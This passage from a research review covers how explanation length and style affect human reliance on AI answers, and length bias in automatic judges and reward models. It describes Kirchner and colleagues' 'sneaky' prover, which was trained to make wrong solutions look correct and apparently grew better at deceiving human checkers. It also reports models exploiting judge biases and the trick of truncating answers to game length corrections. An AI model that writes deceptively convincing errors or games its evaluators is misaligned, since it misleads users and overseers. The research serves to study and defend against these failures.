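To estimate what would happen if a model's stated certainty matched its internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the ratings for which the two already matched. In this subset, readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, but the readers, who had no other knowledge to rely on, were no more accurate in their own choices of answer.

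*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) also reports overconfidence in a fact-checking experiment. Participants who saw retrieved evidence or a model's explanation had an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their judgements were wrong. Those who saw explanations were less confident than those who saw retrieved evidence, whether they were right or wrong. Time spent on the task was barely correlated with accuracy (0.10 overall).

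### Reliance on right and wrong answers

Trusting a model more does no harm if the model is right, so experiments need to report right and wrong answers separately. Kim and colleagues made exactly half of Theta's answers wrong and reported the two halves separately. Each participant answered eight questions, and Theta's replies varied in whether they included an explanation and whether they included links to sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column averages their accuracy over the two halves.

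| Content of the reply | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised participants' agreement with right answers by 11.0 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, also rose from 4.55 to 5.26 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong.

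Agreement with bare wrong answers was unusually high because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions often seemed more plausible than the right ones.

Whether explanations improve accuracy overall depends on how often the model is right. If p is the share of right answers, and agreement rates stay as they are in the table, adding an explanation to a bare answer changes accuracy by

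11.0p − 4.6(1 − p) percentage points

This is positive when p is above about 0.29. Adding an explanation to an answer that already has sources raises agreement by 6.5 points when the answer is right and by 8.7 points when it is wrong, so it improves people's accuracy only if p is above about 0.57. Kim and colleagues note that Theta's accuracy of 50 per cent is far below that of the best models. For a more accurate model, explanations could therefore help on average while making its errors harder to catch. But agreement rates might also change if people learned that the model was usually right.

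The time people spent suggests that some did not read the explanations closely. The explanation for one question, on whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, was 81 words long, which takes about 20 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Across all questions, adding an explanation increased the average time by about 2 seconds for right answers and about 10 seconds for wrong ones. However, participants without an explanation were more likely to write a follow-up question, which would have taken up some of their time.

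Details in an explanation can help a reader reject it. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. A bare "yes" would not have given participants any figures to compare. They agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3 per cent when it was consistent.

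Even so, most participants accepted answers that were contradicted by their own explanations. The evidence from this comparison is also weaker than the evidence from the others, because the contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that people might miss contradictions more often in long or complex replies, but they did not test this.

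Sources were the only addition that reduced agreement with wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong and provided sources, participants were right 37.0 per cent of the time when they clicked and 24.2 per cent when they did not. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may come from more careful participants clicking more often.

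The experiment compares having an explanation with having none, so it can't show whether a 160-word explanation would lead to more reliance than an 80-word one.

### A persuasion experiment with no clear effect of length

The evidence that longer text is more convincing is mixed. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 adults in the United Kingdom to consider a flood barrier for a fictional city. Participants first read an expert assessment that recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks.

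The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone, but its tone was either neutral or warm (with greetings, praise and emojis), and its explanations were either general or tailored to the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 and decided whether to approve the budget.

| Assistant | Average words per answer | Flesch Reading Ease | Fall in confidence in experts |
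|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, general | 97.5 | 26.4 | 11.5 points |
| Neutral, tailored | 118.5 | 39.6 | 4.4 points |
| Warm, general | 97.6 | 33.9 | 4.0 points |
| Warm, tailored | 118.8 | 44.3 | 8.2 points |

The most persuasive assistant wrote the text that was hardest to read and was tied for the shortest answers. When Yazan and colleagues added both length and readability to their statistical model, neither significantly predicted the change in confidence. The standardised coefficient was −0.085 for length (p = 0.25) and −0.133 for readability (p = 0.17). These coefficients give the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.

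The design cannot separate the effect of length from that of tailoring, because the researchers did not assign length independently. Tailoring added about 21 words to an answer in both tones, while the standard deviation of answer length within each condition was only 5 to 9 words. Longer answers were nearly always tailored, so the statistical model had little information to separate the two effects. The effect of readability is also hard to isolate, because both tailoring and warmth made the text easier to read.

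The estimates were unstable as a result. When Yazan and colleagues added length and readability, the coefficient for tailoring on its own went from −0.148 to 0.033, and the coefficient for warmth went from −0.150 to −0.088. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects with their data.

Length alone also can't explain the pattern in the table. Tailoring added the same number of words in both tones, but it made only the neutral assistant less persuasive. Length could still have an effect alongside the other influences. To test for this, researchers would need to assign different lengths and reading levels at random while keeping the arguments, tone and tailoring the same.

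This result does not contradict the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. They compared explanations of about 9, 30 and 100 words, whereas average answer length in the persuasion experiment ranged only from 98 to 119 words. The experiments also measured different outcomes: Steyvers's participants judged whether an answer to a factual question was right, while Yazan's participants reported how far they still believed a group of experts. Because the fictional budget had no correct answer, the persuasion experiment does not show how accurately people spot errors.

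The study shows that ratings and decisions can diverge. Among people who had first approved the budget, between 54 and 60 per cent rejected it after the conversation. There was no detectable difference between the four assistants in this share, even though confidence in the experts fell by different amounts. People who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant as less honest and more biased, but were more likely to side with it. Asking people only how much they trust a model would not reveal these effects on their decisions.

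### Training models to be easier to check

If readers' confidence is a poor guide to correctness, a developer can train a model to write explanations whose errors are easier to find. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this with school-level maths problems. They call an explanation "legible" if people can fully follow and check it.

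Researchers first trained a model with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the starting model wrote them, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful. Length and style changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline came from length.

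Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models against each other. The larger model, the prover, writes solutions. Depending on its prompt, it acts as a helpful prover, which should write correct solutions, or as a misleading prover, which should write wrong solutions that look correct. (They call this second role "sneaky".) A much smaller model, the verifier, scores how convincing each solution is. Training proceeds in rounds:

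1. The researchers collect solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
2. They train the verifier to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The known answers to the problems show which solutions are right.
3. They train the prover by reinforcement learning on a separate set of problems and assign it one of the two roles at random each time. The helpful role earns reward for solutions that are right and convincing, and the misleading role for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
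4. They stop when the misleading prover's wrong solutions convince the verifier as well as the helpful prover's right ones do. They then add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start another round, with both models back at their original weights.

The verifier learns from the increasingly subtle errors that the misleading prover produces. Without these examples, the helpful prover could gain reward by exploiting the verifier's weaknesses instead of writing clear solutions.

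The most effective reward prioritized being convincing over being right. V′ is a solution's score from the verifier minus the average score of a batch of solutions the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the solution suits the prover's role and −V′ when it does not. The table shows the rewards for illustrative scores of 0.8 above and below the average.

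| Solution | V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the misleading role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong and convincing | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |

In this example, the helpful prover gets a lower reward for a right solution that fails to convince the verifier than for a wrong one that convinces it. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that always put correctness first, as their theory recommends, but training went less well. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which would let the verifier tell them apart without learning to recognise errors.

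The size of the verifier also affected the results. Training went similarly when the verifier had between about one-thousandth and one-sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the provers were weak and their solutions hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were again hard to follow. The researchers could not rule out that other training settings would have worked better at these extremes.

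With suitable verifiers, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, the prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were just as easy to check. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

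The reward contains no term for length, so this method does not train a model to be brief. The verifier could reject a short solution that leaves out a necessary step, or a long and muddled one.

Some evidence also suggests that the misleading prover learned to deceive people. Contractors caught a fairly high share of its wrong solutions, but that share fell during training. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this test was a pilot with design flaws. A separate analysis supports the same conclusion. When GPT-4 graded small portions of the wrong solutions, the worst portion still scored very low, but the average score rose as the errors became confined to smaller parts of otherwise sound solutions.

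Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the model's reasoning from the explanation it shows to users, which might avoid some of the loss in accuracy. The model could then reason for as long as it needed and write a clear proof afterwards. In their experiment, the same text had to serve both purposes. Their method also relies on problems with known answers, and they left open how to extend it to problems without known answers, which would include most requests for advice or explanation.

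### Limits of short online experiments

Online experiments are a good way to test whether changing an explanation affects readers' immediate judgements, because researchers can assign explanations at random. They are less informative about experts, because most test people who know little about the subject. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people could not answer, and Steyvers and colleagues expected most of their participants to lack expertise, so these readers had little besides the explanation to base their judgements on.

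An expert can check each claim against what they already know, so a longer explanation may give them more chances to find a mistake. A physics teacher would probably notice the false claim about velocity in the collision example, while a novice would probably miss it. Length could therefore raise a novice's confidence in a wrong answer and lower an expert's. Testing this would require giving people with different levels of knowledge the same explanations at several lengths.

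Long-term use is also difficult to study in a single session. Half of Kim and colleagues' participants finished within about 15 minutes, and half of Yazan and colleagues' participants finished within about 12. Kim's participants never learned whether their answers or Theta's were right. Someone who uses an assistant for months will sometimes discover its mistakes and may become more sceptical of fluent explanations. A long run of correct answers could instead make people check less.

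In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call. They checked sources in 63.8 per cent of the cases where ChatGPT provided them, compared with 25.8 per cent in the online experiment, perhaps because the presence of a researcher made them more careful. Even so, when ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7.

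Time limits can affect which explanations seem easiest to check. Kirchner and colleagues' 45-second limit favours solutions that a reader can follow quickly. An accountant with an afternoon to review a calculation might find more errors in a longer version that shows every intermediate figure.

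## Tests of automatic judges and reward models with edited answers

Automatic judges and reward models often replace human readers in training and evaluation, so researchers also need to know how length affects the scores they give. To test this directly, researchers lengthen or shorten an answer without changing whether it is correct, then check whether the score changes. A correlation between length and score can't isolate the effect of length, because longer answers often contain more useful material.

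### One question with answers of different lengths

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, use questions that contain their own answers. In one of them, a sea monster eats a ship every hundred years, each ship carries twice as many people as the last, and the monster has eaten 847 people in three hundred years. The question is how many people it has eaten in three hundred years. Three possible replies are:

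- Concise and right: "The answer is 847."
- Verbose and right: GPT-4 calls the number of people on the first ship X, solves 7X = 847, works out that the ships carried 121, 242 and 484 people, and adds these up to 847.
- Verbose and wrong: ChatGPT assumes that the first ship carried one person, applies a formula for the sum of a series and concludes that the monster ate about 2.03 × 10⁹⁰ people.

The table gives invented scores from two reward models. It includes a fourth reply, "The answer is 121", which is concise and wrong.

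| Reply | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Concise, right | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Verbose, right | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Verbose, wrong | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Concise, wrong | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The two right replies differ only in length. Model A scores the verbose one 0.9 higher than the concise one, and model B scores it 0.9 lower. The two verbose replies differ only in correctness, and both models score the right one 0.6 higher. Length affects model A's scores more than correctness does, so it scores the verbose wrong reply 0.3 higher than the concise right one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives the wrong reply a 57 per cent probability of being preferred.

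Model B ranks that pair correctly by a wide margin, but it is no better than model A at recognising right answers. It scores the short wrong answer "The answer is 121" above the verbose right reply. Model B would therefore score very well on a test that only compares short right answers with long wrong ones.

### Early tests of judges

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, using answers to MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and asked GPT-4 to rephrase the list without adding information. They then put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a list of five items became ten. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer better than the original answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on 2.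 The judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, so they could recognise exact repetition but often not a paraphrase.

Saito and colleagues also studied GPT-4 as a judge in 2023 and, according to Borisov and colleagues, found that it tended to favour longer answers over shorter ones of comparable quality.

Chiang and Lee then tested whether judges would choose a long answer even when it was wrong. They built a dataset, GSM8K-Zero, by replacing the final question in GSM8K's maths problems with one that asked for a number the problem already stated. On inspection, they judged about 85 per cent of the new questions valid. They collected roughly 100 right and 100 wrong ChatGPT answers that contained needless calculations, and paired each with a short right answer in the form "The answer is 847." GPT-4 and ChatGPT judged every pair in both orders.

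When both answers were right, both judges, ChatGPT and GPT-4, preferred the long one, and their explanations often cited the short one's lack of further detail. When the long answer was wrong, ChatGPT consistently chose it anyway. GPT-4 chose the short right answer in 61 per cent of cases and the long wrong one in 34 per cent.

The answers in these comparisons differ in more than length. Only the long ones show any working, so the judges may have favored them for including an explanation, much as Kim and colleagues' participants did. Zheng and colleagues' padded lists avoid this problem because both versions contain the same explanations.

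### Differences between newer judges

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that newer judges differ in whether they favor longer or shorter answers. He used 50 pairs in which one answer was a copy of the other expanded to about 2.8 times its length with filler and no new facts. An unbiased judge should call a tie or slightly prefer the original. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

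| Judge | Bias score on expanded answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which is weak evidence of a preference for brevity. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro correspond to margins of 22 and 20 pairs.

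Soumik also ran a control with 25 complete answers, each paired with a version cut to about 40 per cent of its length. The longer answer was better in these pairs, and each of the five judges chose it in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. The control helps to interpret the scores near zero, because it shows that GPT-4o favoured longer answers when the extra text was useful, even though filler barely affected its judgements.

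The order of the answers can distort such results. The longer answer came first in 34 of Soumik's 50 expanded pairs, and in an earlier version of his analysis he confused coming first with being longer, which inflated the bias scores. He tried several ways of prompting the judges and combining their verdicts, but none consistently reduced length bias across all models.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports much smaller values. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges had a length bias below 0.011, and 17 were below 0.005. These numbers are not directly comparable with Soumik's score because they are based on the difference in length between two answers and use a different scale. The paper also warns that the result may not hold for other tasks or grading instructions.

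### Five reward models on maths problems

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to three recent reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the research institute AllenAI, and an older one from the OpenAssistant project that is built on the language model DeBERTa. One of the Skywork models led the ranking on RewardBench2, a general test of whether reward models prefer better answers.

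Fein and colleagues took questions from GSM8K and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, attempt each one 100 times. They checked the answers and picked one right and one wrong solution to each question. They then asked the same model to rewrite the right solution "in a much more verbose way", with more explanation, every step in detail and additional context. The rewrite was to be at least two to three times as long and keep the same final answer.

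They left the wrong solutions unedited. These averaged 183.9 words, compared with 171.1 for the concise right solutions and 477.3 for the verbose right ones. The table shows how often each reward model scored the right solution above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Right solution concise | Right solution verbose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 points |
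| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 points |

DeBERTa's accuracy of 83.7 per cent seems to depend on the right solutions being longer than the wrong ones. When the two were about equally long, DeBERTa did no better than chance. It improved only when the right solution was about 2.6 times as long as the wrong one, and a program that always chose the longer solution would also do well on those pairs. If the wrong solutions had been just as long, DeBERTa's accuracy would probably have fallen towards 50 per cent.

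The four newer models showed the opposite pattern. They usually recognised a concise right solution, but lengthening it made them more likely to prefer the wrong one. Each problem had the same wrong solution in both conditions, so lengthening the right one must have switched Skywork-Qwen-8B's preference to the wrong one on at least 13.9 per cent of the problems. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by developers, who had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity and may have taught the models to penalise it.

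The experiment has no verbose wrong solutions, so it does not directly show how often DeBERTa would choose one over a concise right solution. It also cannot show whether the newer models penalise verbose wrong solutions as heavily as verbose right ones.

Another possible explanation for the newer models' results is that the rewrites were worse. Fein and colleagues checked the original solutions but don't report checking the rewritten ones. A small model that expands 171 words to 477 may introduce a false statement or obscure the argument, and a good reward model should then lower the score. Some of the 25-point fall for the AllenAI model could therefore be justified.

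### Removing a length direction from a reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without retraining. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and its last layer converts that list into a score. If the model represents verbosity in a simple way, verbose and concise answers will differ mainly along one direction in the space of hidden states. The procedure has three steps:

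1. Take the final hidden state for each answer in a set of verbose and concise right solutions to the same problems.
2. Subtract the average hidden state of the concise solutions from that of the verbose ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction p.
3. For any new answer with hidden state h, remove the part that lies along p before calculating the score:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

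The dot product p · h measures how far h extends along p. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with p = (0.6, 0.8), and a concise answer had h = (5, 0). The dot product is 3, so h_new = (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). If a verbose version of the answer lies two units further along p, its hidden state is (6.2, 1.6) and its dot product is 5. Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) also gives (3.2, −2.4), so both versions receive the same score.

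Real answers differ in more ways than this, but on GSM8K the method closed much of the gap between accuracy on verbose and concise solutions. It shrank from 34.2 points to 0.8 for DeBERTa, from 13.9 to 3.1 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and from 25.0 to 6.4 for the AllenAI model. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.5, and the change in accuracy on verbose solutions was not statistically significant. The newer models' accuracy on concise solutions changed by no more than a point. DeBERTa ended up at about 46 per cent for both lengths, since removing a bias does not enable a model to recognise right answers.

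One direction may not capture everything a model represents about length. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell verbose solutions from concise ones using a model's hidden states. After they removed one direction from the hidden states, a classifier could barely tell the solutions apart with the AllenAI model but still did fairly well with Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

The method reduced general performance only slightly. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent, within the 5-point margin that Fein and colleagues had set. DeBERTa's correlation between length and score on that benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The other four models started with positive correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, even though they penalised verbosity on GSM8K. Removing the direction raised those correlations slightly.

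The opposite signs are possible because RewardBench2's answers differ in content as well as length. If its longer answers are often better, even a reward model that penalises padding can give them higher scores. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would conclude that these models favour length and that the correction had made the problem worse.

Fein and colleagues then used the reward models to select answers. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 64 candidates and the reward model chose the highest-scoring one. For this test they calculated new directions from other prompts. On GSM8K, the correction raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. That gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent, while none of the other models changed by more than 0.2 points. On the open-ended prompts of AlpacaEval, after an adjustment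 for length, an automatic judge preferred the corrected model's choices for four of the five reward models. For the fifth, the AllenAI model, the corrected choices won 46.2 per cent of the time.

Before any correction, the newer models' scores had almost no correlation with length among the 64 candidates for the same GSM8K problem (between −0.02 and +0.03). If these models strongly penalized length, as the original experiment suggested, a negative correlation might be expected here too. The penalty may appear only at lengths that the candidates rarely reached, or the models may have been reacting to something else in the rewritten solutions.

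### Changes in tone, detail and clarity

The main weakness of edited-answer tests is that it is hard to change only the length of a text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a length edit with an answer about the benefits of exercise. The 10-word original mentions heart health, muscles and stress. The 41-word version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification". A judge that prefers the longer version might be rewarding the length, the extra facts or the technical tone.

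Formatting is another possible confounder. Soumik found that four of his five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose. If a model adds lists whenever it lengthens an answer, a preference for lists will look like length bias.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewriting each answer twice to cancel out the unintended changes that rewriting introduces. Suppose a concise answer with several typing errors scores 1.0. A language model lengthens it but also corrects the errors, and the new version scores 1.3, so length appears to add 0.3. The researcher then asks the model to shorten the new version. The result is concise but still free of errors, and it scores 1.5. The difference between the two rewrites is 1.3 − 1.5 = −0.2, so the added length lowered the score, and correcting the errors had hidden this.

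For an originally concise answer y, the estimate is

effect of length = R(x, long(y)) − R(x, short(long(y)))

where "long" and "short" stand for the two rewrites. For an originally long answer, the researcher shortens it first and then lengthens it again. Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is correct under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their influence on the score must simply add to that of the attribute being tested.

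The first assumption is plausible for typing errors, which a language model tends to correct whether it is lengthening or shortening an answer. It is much less plausible for detail, because lengthening usually adds explanations and shortening usually removes them, so comparing two rewrites does not cancel that difference. Fein and colleagues' instruction explicitly asked for extra explanation, so their test measures the combined effect of length and detail.

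A simpler safeguard is to lengthen answers mechanically. *BabelJudge* (2026) includes an edit that repeats sentences from the answer at its end. No language model rewrites anything, so the tone and facts stay the same, and the result is clearly worse than the original. But few real answers are padded so crudely, so a judge could pass this test and still reward the fluent elaboration that language models produce.

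Researchers can also ask people to judge the same pairs. If people prefer the longer version too, the edit may have improved the answer, and a judge that agrees with them is not necessarily biased. Bharadwaj and colleagues combined this check with double rewriting. For each feature they studied, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority judgement with those of four reward models and three automatic judges. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs. Length was among the features on which the automatic judges disagreed most with people.

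The reward models did worse on jargon, disagreeing with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. In a sample of their training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time. Training on such scores could make explanations more complex without making them longer.

### From a fixed test to a trained model

As the earlier derivation showed, how long a language model's answers will become depends on the starting model and the KL penalty, not only on the reward model's bias on a fixed set of pairs.

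An average can also hide biases that will affect training. For example, a reward model might prefer the longer answer in 70 per cent of pairs about personal advice and 30 per cent of pairs about maths. On an even mixture, it would choose the longer answer half the time and appear unbiased. But a language model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, so training could make its advice longer and its maths answers shorter.

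Fein and colleagues found a similar problem with an alternative correction that adjusts scores according to the overall relation between length and reward. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction cut the average size of the correlation across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. Reinforcement learning favours some answers to a prompt over others, so the correlation within each prompt matters more for training.

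Training also changes the answers that the reward model has to score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that strong optimisation pushes a language model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are less reliable. Choosing the best of 64 candidates has a mild effect of this kind because every candidate comes from the original model, but thousands of training updates can change the outputs much more. A test with solutions of 171 and 477 words doesn't show how the reward model would score one of 1,500 words, so researchers need to repeat the test on answers from the trained model.

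## Adjusting model comparisons for length

Tests with edited answers can reveal a length bias, but most comparisons between models use answers that differ in both length and content. Researchers correct these comparisons in three main ways. They estimate the effect of length by regression and remove it, compare only answers of similar length, or deduct a fixed number of points for extra text.

### Regression in AlpacaEval

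AlpacaEval's judge is GPT-4 Turbo, which also wrote the baseline answers. For each prompt, the judge estimates the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better than the baseline, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark's developers did not correct for length at first, because people had shown biases similar to the judge's in the data they analysed. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, the developers found that models could exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not work on people.

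Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore introduced the length-controlled win rate. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(m preferred to b) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ_m × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

Here m is the evaluated model, b is the baseline and σ is the logistic function. The formula adds up three influences on the judge:

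- θ_m − θ_b is the general difference in strength between the models.
- φ_m × tanh(ΔL / s) is the effect of length. ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of this difference.
- (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x allows for prompts that are harder for the baseline than others.

The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in the length difference has a smaller effect. The function equals 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three.

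To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the remaining predictions over all prompts:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of σ( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

The length term is zero when two answers are equally long, so the adjusted result is the regression's prediction for that case. The adjustment doesn't require rewriting any answers or running the judge again.

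For example, suppose θ_m − θ_b is −0.4, φ_m is 0.8, and the prompt term is zero. If the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the sum is −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21, which gives a raw win rate of 55 per cent. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the win rate falls to 40 per cent.

This example would be hard to handle in practice because the regression needs answers whose length relative to the baseline varies. If a model's answers are always longer by the same amount, the length term is constant, and the regression cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the model's strength.

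To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked models to answer either as concisely as possible while still providing the necessary information, or in as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in per cent.

| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, adjusted | Standard, raw | Standard, adjusted | Verbose, raw | Verbose, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
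| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate varied by 41.4 points depending on the prompt, while its adjusted win rate varied by 9.7 points. The adjustment did not remove the prompt's effect for every model. With standard prompts, Claude 2.1's raw win rate was level with the older GPT-4's, but asking Claude 2.1 for detail put it 8.6 points ahead. Its adjusted win rate was 4.9 points behind GPT-4's with standard prompts, and the same request brought it level.

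The adjustment also reordered the leaderboard. The older GPT-4, whose answers were on average 56 per cent as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A version of Mistral that the company Snorkel had trained with DPO wrote answers 28 per cent longer than the baseline's. Its score fell from 34.9 to 30.0 per cent, and it dropped eight places.

### Truncated answers and simpler corrections

A developer could exploit a correction for length by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters and leaving its best answers at about the baseline's length. The regression would then attribute the failures to their short length and predict that the model would do well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7 per cent and the adjusted win rate was 25.9 per cent.

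Regularisation reduced the problem by penalising large values of the length coefficient φ_m, so that the fit attributes poor results to the model's strength before length. The penalty lowered the adjusted win rate of the truncated answers to 12.2 per cent and had almost no effect on ordinary models.

Dubois and colleagues also compared their method with two simpler corrections. A length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one for prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for prompts where it is shorter. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

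In the table, the correlation measures how closely each method's ranking of models matches that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two anonymous models. Sensitivity is the relative variation in win rate between the concise, standard and verbose prompts.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to prompts about length | Gain from truncating bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
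| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

The length-balanced method is easy to exploit because each group counts for half of the score, however few answers it contains. A developer who truncates nearly all answers needs only a few excellent long ones to score well in one group.

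The rise in correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 is suggestive, but it comes from 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07. Dubois and colleagues tested the method only on AlpacaEval, whose prompts are relatively simple and in English.

### Regression on people's votes

Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving each model a strength β that best explains its wins and losses. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added measures of style to this formula in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which LMSYS (2024) published on its blog:

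P(A preferred to B) = σ( β_A − β_B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄ )

The z terms measure how the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists. The weights w show how strongly each difference affects the vote, and the fit estimates them together with the strengths. For length, the measure is

z₁ = (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B)

where L is the number of tokens. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give a value of 0.02 in favour of the longer one, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33.

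Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest coefficient and the three formatting measures were secondary. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, dropped below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the latest version of ChatGPT-4o, and Llama came third.

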